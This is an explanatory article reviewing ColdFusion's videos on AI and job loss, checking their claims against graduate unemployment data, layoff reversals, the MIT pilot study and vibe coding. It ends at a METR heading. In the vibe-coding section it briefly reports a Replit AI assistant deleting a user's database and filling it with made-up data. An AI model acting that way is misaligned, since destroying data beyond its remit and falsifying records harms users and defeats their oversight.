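# Dagogo Altraide's ColdFusion videos on AI, automation and job loss

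## The channel and its videos on AI art, music and robots, to 2024

Dagogo Altraide is an Australian film-maker who creates and narrates ColdFusion, a YouTube channel of documentaries about technology and business. He comes from Perth and studied mechanical engineering and then marketing, according to the author biography *Dagogo Altraide*. OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis* put the channel at 5.3 million subscribers and 588 videos in October 2026. Most of those videos are not about AI. Of the 38 that Episode Calendar's *ColdFusion* lists for 2024, about ten deal with it, while others cover subjects such as Boeing, microplastics and a Vietnamese bank fraud. But Altraide has often returned to AI and what it may do to people's work since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and his channel is large enough to reach many people who don't read research on labour economics.

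In an interview for Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires* (2017), Altraide said that a video on a news story took about three days of research and a big project up to two weeks. He wanted no scene to last more than five seconds, and he wanted viewers with the sound off to get a rough idea of the subject from the pictures. YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, an unsigned profile, says the videos usually combine archive footage with Altraide's narration and show no host on screen. This style makes the films clear, but the evidence goes by fast. A 26-minute video that follows the five-second rule has more than 300 scenes, and a figure from a bank or a university may appear in only one or two of them.

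The text under a ColdFusion video doesn't always list sources for viewers who want to look up a figure. The description of a March 2023 video on GPT-4, which survives in reworded form in AIPressRoom's *AI is Evolving Quicker Than You Suppose [GPT-4 and beyond]*, credits the music, a video clip and Altraide as producer, but lists no sources. A copy of the page for ColdFusion's *SORA AI’s Problems [And Solutions]* (2024) also lists none, though it points to a podcast, an earlier episode, Altraide's music and his book.

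ColdFusion's video titles also change after release, so they are weak evidence of what Altraide thinks. He released his video on AI music on 30 April 2024 under the title recorded in TheTVDB's *AI Just Ended Music (Now it’s Personal)* (2024). Two days later the title was a question, as in Recall's *Did AI Just End Music?* (2024), and later still a narrower question, as in Summify's *Did AI Just End Human Made Music?*. Rewording the title as a question softened the claim. Other title changes strengthen the claim. For example, "How the US Debt Crisis Affects Us All" is listed in Summify's *ColdFusion* as "America's Debt Crisis Is Bigger Than You Think".

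### Tasks and jobs

Much of what follows depends on the difference between a task and a job. In a recording studio, for example, three sound engineers might each spend a third of the week on mastering, the final polish of a recording before release. A tool that suggests settings to an engineer who still does the mastering is augmentation, because it helps with a task and the engineer stays in the job. Software that does the mastering by itself is automation, because it takes over a task the studio used to pay a person to do.

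Even then nobody has lost a job. The studio can keep all three engineers and record more music or, if customers don't want more, produce the same amount with two and let the third go. Which happens depends on demand, prices and the studio's owner, so a demonstration of the software can't show whether an engineer will lose a job.

### From ChatGPT to Sora

The earliest of the AI videos with a clear forecast about employment is "It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)", from around December 2022. Machine-made summaries by TwinMind and Summify agree on the outline of the forecast, in which AI first assists professionals and eventually reduces the number of workers a field needs. They describe translators as already affected, artists as panicking, and white-collar jobs as next. Retraining and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, appear as possible responses.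 Neither summary separates Altraide's words from those of the people he quotes, so the forecast may be a guest's.

The case for fewer workers also depended on better, cheaper machines that did not exist yet. The same video showed ChatGPT confidently explaining that a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air, and reported that an economics professor had placed a ChatGPT essay in the bottom fifth of the class. According to TwinMind, the video estimated that each answer cost about five cents, too much for a service on the scale of Google's search engine. Expecting improvement was reasonable, and the improvement came. But predicting that better machines would lead to fewer workers also required evidence about employers, and a video made within weeks of ChatGPT's release could hardly have had any.

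Altraide followed it in spring 2023 with two videos called "AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think". The March one covered two weeks of releases, including the language model GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney v5, as described in TheTVDB's *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think [GPT-4 and beyond]* (2023). The April one, listed in TheTVDB's *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think Pt. 2 (Art and Beyond)* (2023), covered AutoGPT, a fake song imitating the rapper Drake, AI art and copyright law. AutoGPT was an early AI agent, a system meant to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. All of these topics relate to somebody's paid work, though the episode description contains no claim about jobs. Copyright is also a separate worry from automation, because a singer whose voice a stranger imitates may lose income or control even if no employer has given the singer's work to a machine.

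In February 2024, ColdFusion released "SORA AI's Problems [And Solutions]", a video about Sora, OpenAI's new tool for generating video from written prompts. The description in TheTVDB's *SORA AI’s Problems [And Solutions]* (2024) raises the implications of such a system in general terms, while viewers discussed jobs in the comments. One noted that the picture agency Shutterstock had partnered with OpenAI, and expected stock footage to be struggling to survive soon. A graphic designer reported using AI that day to make material for a design, then assembling the final piece by hand, and expected trouble once AI could do all of it better than an experienced person. The ChatGPT video describes the same order of events. Commenters on a ColdFusion video are not a representative sample of designers.

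Nicol Turner Lee and Natasha White of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, were blunter a few months later. *How OpenAI's Sora hurts the creative industries* (2024) said that the film industry had already been eliminating jobs in tandem with its adoption of AI, and that Sora could speed this up. "In tandem" describes timing rather than cause, though, and Hollywood had other reasons to cut jobs in those years, including the 2023 strikes.

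### Robots for the warehouse

"The Race For AI Robots Just Got Real", from March 2024, covers employment in more detail than the channel's other videos that year. Its description in TheTVDB's *The Race For AI Robots Just Got Real (OpenAI, NVIDIA and more)* (2024) mentions companies "looking to replace warehouse workers". The main company is Figure AI, a Californian start-up then worth $2.6 billion, whose humanoid robot Figure 01 used OpenAI's models to see and talk. In the company's demonstration, the robot handed over an apple because it was the only food on the table, explained the choice, and put dishes in a rack. Figure said that the footage was unaltered and that no one was controlling the robot remotely. TwinMind's *The Race For AI Robots Just Got Real (OpenAI, NVIDIA and more)* lists a lag between command and response, and limited walking, among the robot's weak points.

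The video offers two pieces of evidence about work, and they don't fit together very well. One is a labour shortage, with 10 million unfilled jobs in the United States, 7 million of them in essential roles such as warehousing, transport and retail, and only 6 million people available to fill them. Summify's *The Race For AI Robots Just Got Real (OpenAI, NVIDIA and more)* presents the shortage as Figure's own case for its product, and a company that sells robots has an incentive to describe the market this way. The other is a prediction that warehouses would run out of people to hire by 2024, the year the video came out. If the shortage is real, a robot that fills an empty post removes nobody's job. It may still hold down wages, since employers short of staff would otherwise have to pay more, but that is a different harm from the one in the description.

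The other part is a Goldman Sachs estimate from 2023 that AI could cause the loss or diminishment of more than 300 million jobs. A diminished job still exists, perhaps with fewer hours or duller duties, or perhaps without the tedious tasks that took up a third of the week. The fields listed as most at risk (law, architecture, engineering, finance, management, sales, healthcare, design) are mostly desk work. They support a point that both summaries credit to the video, that AI had reached cognitive jobs before manual ones, contrary to what people used to expect, but they provide very little evidence that humanoid robots are about to replace warehouse workers.

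Figure had an agreement to test its robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, but according to TwinMind, no performance reports were available yet. A rival, Agility Robotics' Digit, cost $250,000 and could lift 35 pounds. Another robot could work 22 hours a day with battery swaps, and deliveries were due to start in 2025. Beyond these specifications, a buyer would need to know how many boxes an hour a robot moves, how often it drops one, and who repairs it. Altraide seems to have been aware of the gap, since according to both summaries the video leaves open whether robots will replace people or only take over the menial parts of their work. He returned to humanoids in September 2025 with a video listed on TheTVDB as *Forget AI, The Robots Are Coming!* (2025).

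### Hidden workers

The next AI video, "AI Deception: How Tech Companies Are Fooling Us", came out in April 2024, weeks after the one on robots. It opens with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine of 1770 with a man hidden inside. Databerry's *AI Deception*, another machine-made summary, gives Amazon's Just Walk Out as the modern counterpart. This system let shoppers take goods off the shelf and leave without stopping at a till. According to the video, about a thousand people in India watched and labelled footage to keep the bills accurate.

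Daily Hive cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that 70% of the system's transactions in 2022 needed help from human reviewers. Amazon disputes that figure. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* uses the word "fauxtomation" for human labour presented as AI. If the 70% figure is right, the cashier's task had mostly moved from a person at a till to a lower-paid person at a screen on another continent. The cashier is out of work whether the task is automated or outsourced, so the number of lost jobs doesn't by itself show how capable the machines are. A company can also announce that AI now does a job that it has in fact outsourced.

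The video seems to have contained little about employment. Databerry mentions layoffs and the replacement of workers in one general paragraph, which gives no figures and names no employers. Most of the rest concerns investors and consumers: companies that stretch the term AI to raise money, half-finished products, and the possibility that the industry was at the peak of a hype cycle and about to decline.

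### Music

Altraide followed "AI Deception" at the end of the same month with another video on AI, "AI Just Ended Music (Now it's Personal)", which suggests that the earlier video did not mark a turn to scepticism. He releases music himself under the name Burn Water, which presumably explains the second half of the title. The video covered Udio and Suno, two services that turn a written prompt into a finished song with vocals, and featured Rick Beato, a musician and YouTuber, as the guest.

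The argument about livelihoods, according to Summify, is that AI tracks could flood the market and lower the value of music, much as printing money lowers the value of money. The people most exposed are those who write stock or royalty-free music, which companies buy by the track for advertisements. This is the most convincing claim about jobs in any of the early videos because it identifies both a group of workers and how they could lose income. Buyers of stock music have no particular attachment to whoever played it, so if a machine can supply a suitable track for almost nothing, composers can't compete on price.

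Beato did not expect AI to replace musicians entirely. He thought it would dilute the market, reduce musicians' incomes and speed up some tasks, and that an AI song could one day top the charts if listeners liked it. He was confident that musicians would remain because people enjoy playing real instruments. That enjoyment shows that people will go on making music, but it is little evidence that anyone will pay them for it.

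The video's other defence of musicians, which has a similar weakness, is that listeners want the mess and feeling of a human life behind a song, and that live performance may become worth more as recordings get cheap. This seems right for concerts, but it works for recordings only if listeners know who made them. The video included a 1997 experiment in which listeners mistook a music theory teacher's imitation of Bach for a computer's work. Without reliable labels, listeners who can't tell the difference can't choose to pay more for human recordings.

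Altraide's team also released a long conversation with the same guest on its podcast, Through The Web, titled *Why AI Can Never Replace Musicians feat. Rick Beato*. The podcast presented musicians as irreplaceable, although the video with Beato announced the end of music. One of the podcast's chapters covers a more useful question, whether it will be harder to become a professional musician. Fortune (2024) reported a gloomy answer in June of that year from Martin Clancy, a music professor who chairs an AI ethics board at the engineers' association IEEE. Clancy said that most musicians and producers already needed two or three other jobs to make a living, and that producers could now sample AI-generated songs for free. For them, losing one modest source of income may be enough to end a career, without any employer announcing a layoff.

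### The case for AI, and the end of Sora

In September 2024 Altraide published "Are we all wrong about AI?", in effect a defence of the technology. Recall's summary, *Are We All Wrong About AI?* (2024), lists useful applications: faster preparation of the masks used in chip-making, maps of the surviving kelp forests off Tasmania, better artificial limbs, and a tool that diagnoses rheumatic heart disease in children. The summary is rough, and misnames Altraide as "Toogo", but it reports that he closes by hoping viewers will think less badly of AI. It doesn't mention job loss, and the examples help to explain why. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, used AI to sift 23.6 million candidate materials for a battery that needs 70% less lithium. Nobody had the job of testing that many materials by hand, so AI extended what the research team could attempt. On the evidence of 2024, Altraide believed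 both that AI could be useful in this way and that it was undercutting composers of stock music, and the two views are compatible.

Altraide also attributed some economic problems to causes other than AI. The description of his November 2024 video "Why is Gen Z so Poor?" cites inflation, interest rates and housing.

The forecasts about creative work were harder to check than the ones about robots, because freelance musicians and designers seldom appear in layoff announcements. A proper test would compare commissions and fees for the same kind of work before and after the new tools arrived. Altraide instead followed up on one of the tools. His April 2026 video, "OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos", came after OpenAI decided to give up on its video generator. The company set 26 April as the last day for Sora's app and website and 24 September for its API, according to *OpenAI Exits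 Video Generation*.

The video attributed Sora's shutdown mostly to money. Summify's *OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos* puts the cost of running Sora at up to $15 million a day, a Forbes estimate, and its lifetime revenue at $2.1 million. Cliprise's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora* (2026), a page from a vendor in the same market, gives a cost of $1 million a day. Sora's lifetime revenue would have covered about three and a half hours of running costs at the higher figure or about two days at the lower, so Sora cost far more than it earned on either estimate. digifella's *OpenAI Sora’s Demise* (2026) adds the legal risk of generating copyrighted characters on demand, and competition from Google's Veo and Adobe's Firefly.

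Sora's failure as a business for OpenAI is limited comfort to film editors, because rivals still sell the same capability, and a tool that loses money can still take people's work for as long as somebody funds it. The video also returned to Figure AI, whose partnership with OpenAI had been a main subject of the 2024 film on robots. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had since ended the partnership and called OpenAI's contribution close to worthless. OpenAI, meanwhile, was moving its effort into coding and business productivity tools for the kind of white-collar work that the 2022 ChatGPT video had described as next in line for automation.

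## The August 2025 video on graduates, and which jobs it called safe

ColdFusion released "Gen Z Graduates Are in Crisis", a video about white-collar work, on 13 August 2025. Gen Z means people born from about 1997 onwards, many of whom left university after ChatGPT came out. The channel's description on Episode Calendar mentions the threat of AI and a sluggish job market. Summify's machine-made summary, *Why Gen Z Graduates Are in Crisis*, gives the argument in more detail.

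The video begins with graduates who have applied for hundreds of jobs and found none, and with an unemployment rate for recent graduates well above the rate for all workers. Altraide then argues that AI is taking over entry-level jobs, where newcomers learn a profession by working in it. Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, but they created new ones that people could move into. AI can do cognitive work in general, so it may be able to do the new jobs as well.

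Most of the video's long-term pessimism depends on that last step, which was a forecast. Summify also reports that AI's success at replacing people varied. As long as AI does some office tasks well and others badly, a copywriter who loses work to it can move towards the tasks it does badly. That stops being possible only if AI becomes good and cheap at nearly everything an office worker might switch to.

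The other causes the video gives have little to do with AI. Trade disputes and tariffs had made companies nervous, so they had stopped hiring without firing many people. The economist Brad DeLong had made much the same argument in Fortune (2025) eleven days earlier. Changing employer no longer brought bigger pay rises than staying put, so people kept their jobs and fewer positions opened up. Remote jobs had become scarce. Meanwhile, student debt was growing, the extra pay from a degree was shrinking, and fewer young Americans were enrolling at university.

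Summify lists AI first among these causes and treats it as a primary one, but most of the economists in the video give other reasons. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, says companies don't want entry-level workers because training them takes time. Brett Ryan of Deutsche Bank blames uncertainty over tariffs. David Deming of Harvard describes young workers as an investment that companies cut first when times are uncertain. LinkedIn's head of economics (probably Kory Kantenga, who holds that post for the Americas according to Cal State's *Dr. Kory Kantenga*) says employers want people who can work with AI. That demand is a reason to learn AI tools, and it fits augmentation better than automation.

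The video's support for AI as a main cause seems to come from individual cases, including a man whose own video about AI replacing his skills went viral. Kimbrough was more cautious than Altraide about AI's effect on jobs. IT Brief UK quotes Kimbrough as saying, "It's not elimination so much that we're seeing." In Kimbrough's view, AI was displacing particular tasks within a role.

### Trades, nursing and robots

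According to Summify, jobs in writing, creative work, coding and administration are at risk, while skilled trades, nursing and some kinds of engineering are safer. The video also suggests that graduates who don't want to retrain keep learning to use AI and start a business with its help.

Nursing and engineering have held up well so far. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Semafor in May 2026 that graduates in computer science, business and data analytics were struggling most, while nurses, therapists and civil engineers could still find work. The evidence on trades is mixed. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, told Semafor that someone who can level a cement floor could earn $260,000 working on data centres. But *The job market for young people is brutal*, an article in The Atlantic, cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi's finding that since June 2023 unemployment among young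 workers has risen most in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as construction. High interest rates can reduce home building and put builders out of work even if AI doesn't threaten their jobs.

The suggestions about AI skills and businesses are harder to assess. The number of LinkedIn users who list themselves as a founder has tripled since 2022, but anyone can do that, whether or not their business pays a wage. Semafor also interviewed Vaishali Hireraddi, a master's student in business analytics who paid $100 a month for Anthropic's Claude, built AI projects to show recruiters and used it to tailor applications. After applying for 500 jobs, Hireraddi had two offers, both unpaid. One student's experience is weak evidence, but learning AI tools gives no advantage if every applicant learns the same ones.

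Five weeks after the graduates video, on 16 September 2025, Altraide released "Forget AI, The Robots Are Coming!". The case for the trades as safe work is that they need hands-on skill and judgement, so robots threaten them more directly than chatbots do. According to Summify, the video contrasted the humanoids of a decade earlier, which were slow and often cost over half a million dollars, with an acrobatic one from the Chinese company Unitree priced under $6,000. It also treated a working humanoid for around $2,000 as foreseeable.

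The September video's arguments for building robots in human shape weaken the case for two of the jobs the August video recommended. A humanoid can climb stairs and use tools made for people, and an electrician's work requires both. People may also accept a human-like machine more readily in elder care, which overlaps with nursing.

It offered little evidence that the danger was close, though. The robots in it sorted packages, did household chores and repeated simple factory jobs, and a robot that can do a somersault may still be unable to find a leak behind a wall. But a 22-year-old who becomes an electrician may work for forty years, and the robots of 2025 are a poor guide to what robots will be able to do for most of that time. The video's figures are easier to check than those in the 2023 and 2024 videos because its description links to a document of sources. The description survives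 in a Vietnamese copy, ColdFusion's *Quên AI đi, Robot Đang Đến!* (2025).

### Graduate unemployment

The graduates video was right that recent graduates had higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole. The usual source for these figures is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its data showed a rate of nearly 6% for degree holders in their twenties and about 4% nationally, according to Slashdot's *Recent College Graduates Face Higher Unemployment Than Other Workers*. The rate was 6.9% for people aged 22 to 27 without a degree.

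That last figure counts against the claim that a degree has lost its value, because graduates were still less likely to be unemployed than other people their age. The national rate includes people of fifty who have been in the same job for years, and newcomers usually find it harder to get work, whatever their education.

The reversal is also older than ChatGPT. In *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, Olson (2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, about a year before the pandemic. The gap has grown since, and by June 2026 it was the widest on record.

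Graduate unemployment has not surged since the video came out. The New York Fed's *College labor market* gives an average of 5.3% for the third quarter of 2025 and about 5.7% for the fourth, and Quartz (2026) reports 5.7% for the first quarter of 2026. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), published in November, has the latest figure, 5.2%. That is below the third-quarter 2025 average but above the 4.8% that Fortune's *Stop blaming Gen Z. The workforce system is broken* (2025) gives for June 2025, so whether the rate has risen or fallen since the video depends on the starting point. The 5.2% rate is far below the 30% that US senator Mark Warner predicted in spring 2026 for the next two years.

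The unemployment rate understates the problem because it counts a programmer who settles for a café job as employed. The New York Fed separately tracks underemployment, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't normally require a degree. It was 42.5% at the end of 2025, fell to 41.5% early in 2026 and was back at 42.5% in the November report.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best evidence for the video's claim about AI came out about two weeks later. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each by age. According to AEI's *Did the canaries just die*, employment growth for young workers between 2022 and 2025 was 13% lower in occupations highly exposed to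 AI, such as programming and customer service, than in less exposed ones.

The 13% figure is relative to less exposed occupations. If the number of young workers in those occupations grew from 100 to 110, a 13% shortfall would put exposed occupations that also started at 100 at about 96. It doesn't mean that 13% of young workers lost their jobs, and part of the shortfall may be people whom companies never hired.

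Brynjolfsson's team compared workers within the same companies, so a company's bad year can't easily explain the result. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not see the same decline. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson says this is because AI lacks the unwritten knowledge people pick up on the job, so senior staff compete with it less. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly for automation, and it was not limited to computing or to jobs that people can do at home.

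### Interest rates, trade, immigration and remote work

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in June 2026 that AI was not the cause of graduates' unemployment. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, Slok found that graduates' unemployment began to diverge from the general rate around April 2022, about six months before ChatGPT, when companies had barely begun to use AI. The sectors where graduates cluster are exposed to AI, but they are also the most sensitive to rising interest rates, uncertainty over trade and slowing immigration. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and uncertainty over tariffs makes it riskier, so companies put off hiring. Slower immigration can also reduce openings for other workers, because companies short of staff find it harder to grow.

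Only one of Slok's three causes, interest rates, fits the April 2022 date. The Federal Reserve began raising them early that year, whereas President Trump's new tariffs and immigration crackdown came in 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. The tariffs and crackdown may have kept the gap open or widened it, but AI may have done so too. Slok's high-exposure industries include warehousing and storage, so Slok and the Stanford team are partly measuring different workers.

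Remote work may be a stronger alternative to AI as an explanation for graduates' trouble finding work. Deming, whom the video cited on why companies cut young workers first, told OPB that junior hiring began to fall before ChatGPT and that remote work was the more likely reason. CBS News reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% from 2017 to 2019 and 3.7% from 2022 to 2025, and that researchers at the New York Fed attribute most of the rise to remote work, because managers find it harder to train newcomers from a distance. The video, by contrast, listed the scarcity of remote jobs among graduates' problems. Both could be true if the remaining remote jobs go to experienced workers.

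The Fed researchers also tried to rule out AI. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment as low-hire, low-fire job market continues*, they compared younger and older workers in occupations equally exposed to AI and still found a gap. But Brynjolfsson's explanation also predicts this gap, because it holds that AI hurts junior programmers and spares senior ones. An equally large gap in occupations that AI hardly touches would be better evidence against his explanation.

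In the most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used US household survey data for June, July and August 2026. They chose that summer because it might be the first in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to appear. They compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees, so that a general slowdown would cancel out. They found no significant increase. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They found some sign of a link with remote work.

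This is better evidence on the timing than Slok's, because it covers a period when companies were already using AI. But it doesn't directly contradict the Stanford result. Fairlie and Wu measured whether graduates as a group were out of work, while Brynjolfsson's team measured how many young people held jobs in particular occupations. If young programmers move into other jobs, the number working in programming falls, but graduate unemployment may hardly change.

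Even within one occupation, the causes are hard to separate. Programming is exposed to AI, easy to do from home and sensitive to interest rates, and many companies overhired for such work during the pandemic. AI's effects are also hard to tell apart from the effects of employers' expectations about it. Chief executives told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that they assumed AI would soon do much of the work of junior staff, so they had stopped replacing those who left. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes this from AI actually taking over young workers' tasks, since a company that holds off hiring because it is uncertain about AI behaves much like one that is uncertain about tariffs.

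In ADP's records, all of these companies simply have fewer young programmers. The companies' own explanations don't help much, because an employer can blame AI for cuts that have other causes. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether AI, senior staff or nobody now does the work that the missing juniors used to do.

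## The autumn 2025 videos on regretted layoffs and AI coding

When an employer replaces staff with AI and then reverses the decision, that gives some idea of whether the AI was doing the work. Altraide gathered such cases in "Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong", released on 30 September 2025, seven weeks after the graduates video. According to its description on TheTVDB (2025), AI has disrupted certain jobs, but companies that rushed to adopt it have come to regret it. The video also circulated under a calmer title, "Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI".

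A forum post, *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI*, preserves the video's source list. The list has 20 different links, including eight to The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and five to posts on TikTok, Instagram, X and Reddit. It links to news stories rather than the original sources for two widely repeated statistics, one from a survey of business leaders and one from an MIT report. It also includes *The companies laying off staff for AI today will regret it* (2025), an opinion piece by Ebert, an executive at an AI company. Ebert predicted regret within five years, so the piece can't show that companies already regretted their layoffs.

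The video probably covered successes as well as failures. *Two videos on When Replacing Humans With AI Backfires* (2026), a machine-made summary, seems to cover it, since the cases match. The summary also lists companies that did well with AI by choosing one specific problem and buying a specialised tool for it.

### A bank, a drive-through and a survey

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the clearest reversal. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to a workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, saying that the jobs were not redundant and that its assessment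 "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

The video's source for this was Gizmodo's *Bank Fires Workers in Favor of AI Chatbot*, whose full headline says the bank rehired the workers because the chatbot was terrible at the job. But Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the bank let the 45 workers choose between staying in their current roles, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a redundancy payment, so some of them may never have left. Gizmodo gives no data on how well the chatbot handled calls, and acknowledges that the details weren't available. The bank's arithmetic also looks doubtful, since 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine each per working day, a light load for a call centre unless the calls are long.

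Taco Bell's voice ordering is a weaker example because nobody reported any layoffs. The chain had installed AI ordering at more than 500 American drive-throughs since 2023. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes the prank order that seemingly crashed the system. It also describes a clip, viewed 21.5 million times, in which a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the AI keeps asking what he wants to drink. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said that people were sometimes better placed to take orders, especially in busy restaurants, and that Taco Bell would coach staff on when to step in.

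The company also said the system had successfully processed two million orders. *Taco Bell Has Processed 2M+ Drive-Thru Orders Using AI* (Haynes, 2024) quotes the parent company giving the same figure in November 2024, when about 300 restaurants had the system, so the true total was probably much higher by the time of the video. Neither the total nor the viral clips give an error rate, which a restaurant owner would need to compare the AI with a human order-taker. Other chains were still investing in voice AI. McDonald's had dropped a trial with IBM, but according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*, it was working on a replacement with Google, and Wendy's was expanding its own system.

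The survey covers far more companies. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports answers given by 1,163 senior leaders, mostly at large organisations, in February and March 2025. Of these, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is roughly 250 people, or about one in five of those surveyed. The video's source was Shein's *‘We Acted Too Quickly’* (2025). Its headline, that over half of companies regret AI-driven layoffs, is easy to misread as meaning half of all companies.

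A leader who admits a wrong decision may have dismissed the wrong person, cut too many people or cut them too early, none of which means that AI failed at the work. Orgvue also sells workforce planning software, which regretted layoffs give companies a reason to buy. A year later, Orgvue asked about rehiring, which is more concrete than regret. TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) reported that 32% of organisations that had cut staff for AI's promised savings had since had to rehire, which suggests that about two-thirds had not. In July 2026, CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) reported a much higher level of regret among 600 HR leaders. That survey came from Careerminds, which sells services to companies that are laying people off.

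### The MIT report on AI pilots

The most famous statistic in the video's listed sources is that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Fortune (2025) first reported it on 18 August, and technology shares fell that week. Three days later, Fortune cautioned in another article that investors had treated the research as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what it had found.

The report itself is Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune gave larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. The 95% comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

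| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The headline comes from the second row. But 80% of the organisations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they shouldn't be counted as failed pilots. Of the 20% that did, a quarter succeeded. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, makes this point and adds that 5% of 52 organisations is only two or three. One or two different answers would have changed the headline considerably. For general-purpose chatbots, the success rate was about four in five.

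Challapally and colleagues are partly to blame for the confusion, since they write of a 95% failure rate themselves. They also defined success strictly, counting a task-specific tool only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that broke even would fail, and so might one that needed another year. The appendix instead defines success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. They also report that about 67% of tools developed with outside vendors reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. Both rates are above the quarter implied by the chart, so they presumably used a looser definition of deployment for these figures.

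They attribute the failures to tools that didn't remember, learn or adapt. Their proposed remedy includes NANDA, an MIT project on infrastructure for AI agents. According to Wiblin, all four of them had some connection to the project. They may be right about the remedy, but readers of the news coverage mostly knew the work as "the MIT study" and took it for independent academic research.

Even a better survey of this kind would not measure whether AI can do a job. Testing that would require giving an AI and a worker the same tasks and comparing the results. A pilot can fail because staff won't use the tool, which was the most common obstacle in the report, or because nobody connected it to the company's other software. It can also succeed without replacing anyone, if the tool was meant to help workers do their jobs.

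The report contains some evidence about jobs, which the 95% headline obscured. Executives at companies that had got AI working put the resulting cuts at 5% to 20% of customer support and administrative processing work. Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts. The people who lose work when such a contract ends are employed by the supplier, often in another country, so the company can truthfully say it has laid off nobody. In technology and media, more than 80% of executives expected to hire fewer people within two years, which fits the August video better than the September one.

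### Reversals as evidence

The cases in the video show that some managers cut jobs before checking whether the AI could do the work, as the Commonwealth Bank admitted it had. When a company announces that AI has made a team redundant, it may therefore only be predicting that AI can do the team's work.

But a collection of reversals can't show how common they are. If 1,000 companies replaced some staff with AI and 50 changed their minds, a film-maker would have plenty of material even though 95% had stuck with their decision. Companies that replace staff successfully have little reason to publicise it, and customers don't film AI that works. An AI's failure to handle a bank's calls in July 2025 is also weak evidence about the models the bank could buy a year later, and some of the companies that brought people back may try again.

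### The case for and against vibe coding

Five weeks later Altraide turned to programming, the occupation central to the argument about graduates. His 22-minute video "Are We Really Ready for AI Coding?" came out on 7 November 2025, according to TheTVDB's *Are We Really Ready for AI Coding?* (2025). It is about vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code it writes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term earlier that year.

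Summify's *Are We Really Ready for AI Coding?* gives Lovable as the main example in favour of AI coding. Users of the Swedish company's product describe an app in ordinary language and get a working version. In its first year, Lovable reported more than $100 million in annualised revenue and over 10 million projects. In the video's test, it quickly produced a prototype that worked on phones and desktops, but the design was bland and the layout was hard to change. Revenue of about $10 per project suggests that most projects were experiments, not products with paying customers.

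Most of the video's criticism of AI coding concerns code that looks fine to someone who can't read it. One AI-written multiplayer game used pickle, a Python tool for storing and sending data. Loading pickle data from a stranger can run the stranger's code, so an attacker could have taken over players' computers. Another app leaked private messages and images. The video also features a software engineer, CJ, who got different results from the same prompt on different days and no longer enjoyed the work.

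The video opens with the best-known accident, in which an AI assistant from Replit deleted a user's database. *When AI goes wrong*, an account by the venture capital firm Boldstart, identifies the user as Lemkin, a non-programmer who had called building software "a dopamine hit". The AI also filled the database with made-up data. Lemkin complained that Replit didn't properly separate the test version of an app from the live one. Professional programmers routinely keep the two apart, so the accident supports the video's argument for human oversight. Replit could also fix the poor separation without a better AI model.

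In the video, Altraide concluded that vibe coding suits landing pages and early prototypes, while important software still needs people to design, test and review it. On this view AI augments experienced engineers, but the conclusion is less reassuring for freelancers who make landing pages for a living. Some of Lovable's users would otherwise have hired a freelancer and others would have built nothing, and the number of projects doesn't show how many are in each group.

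### METR's trial of AI coding tools

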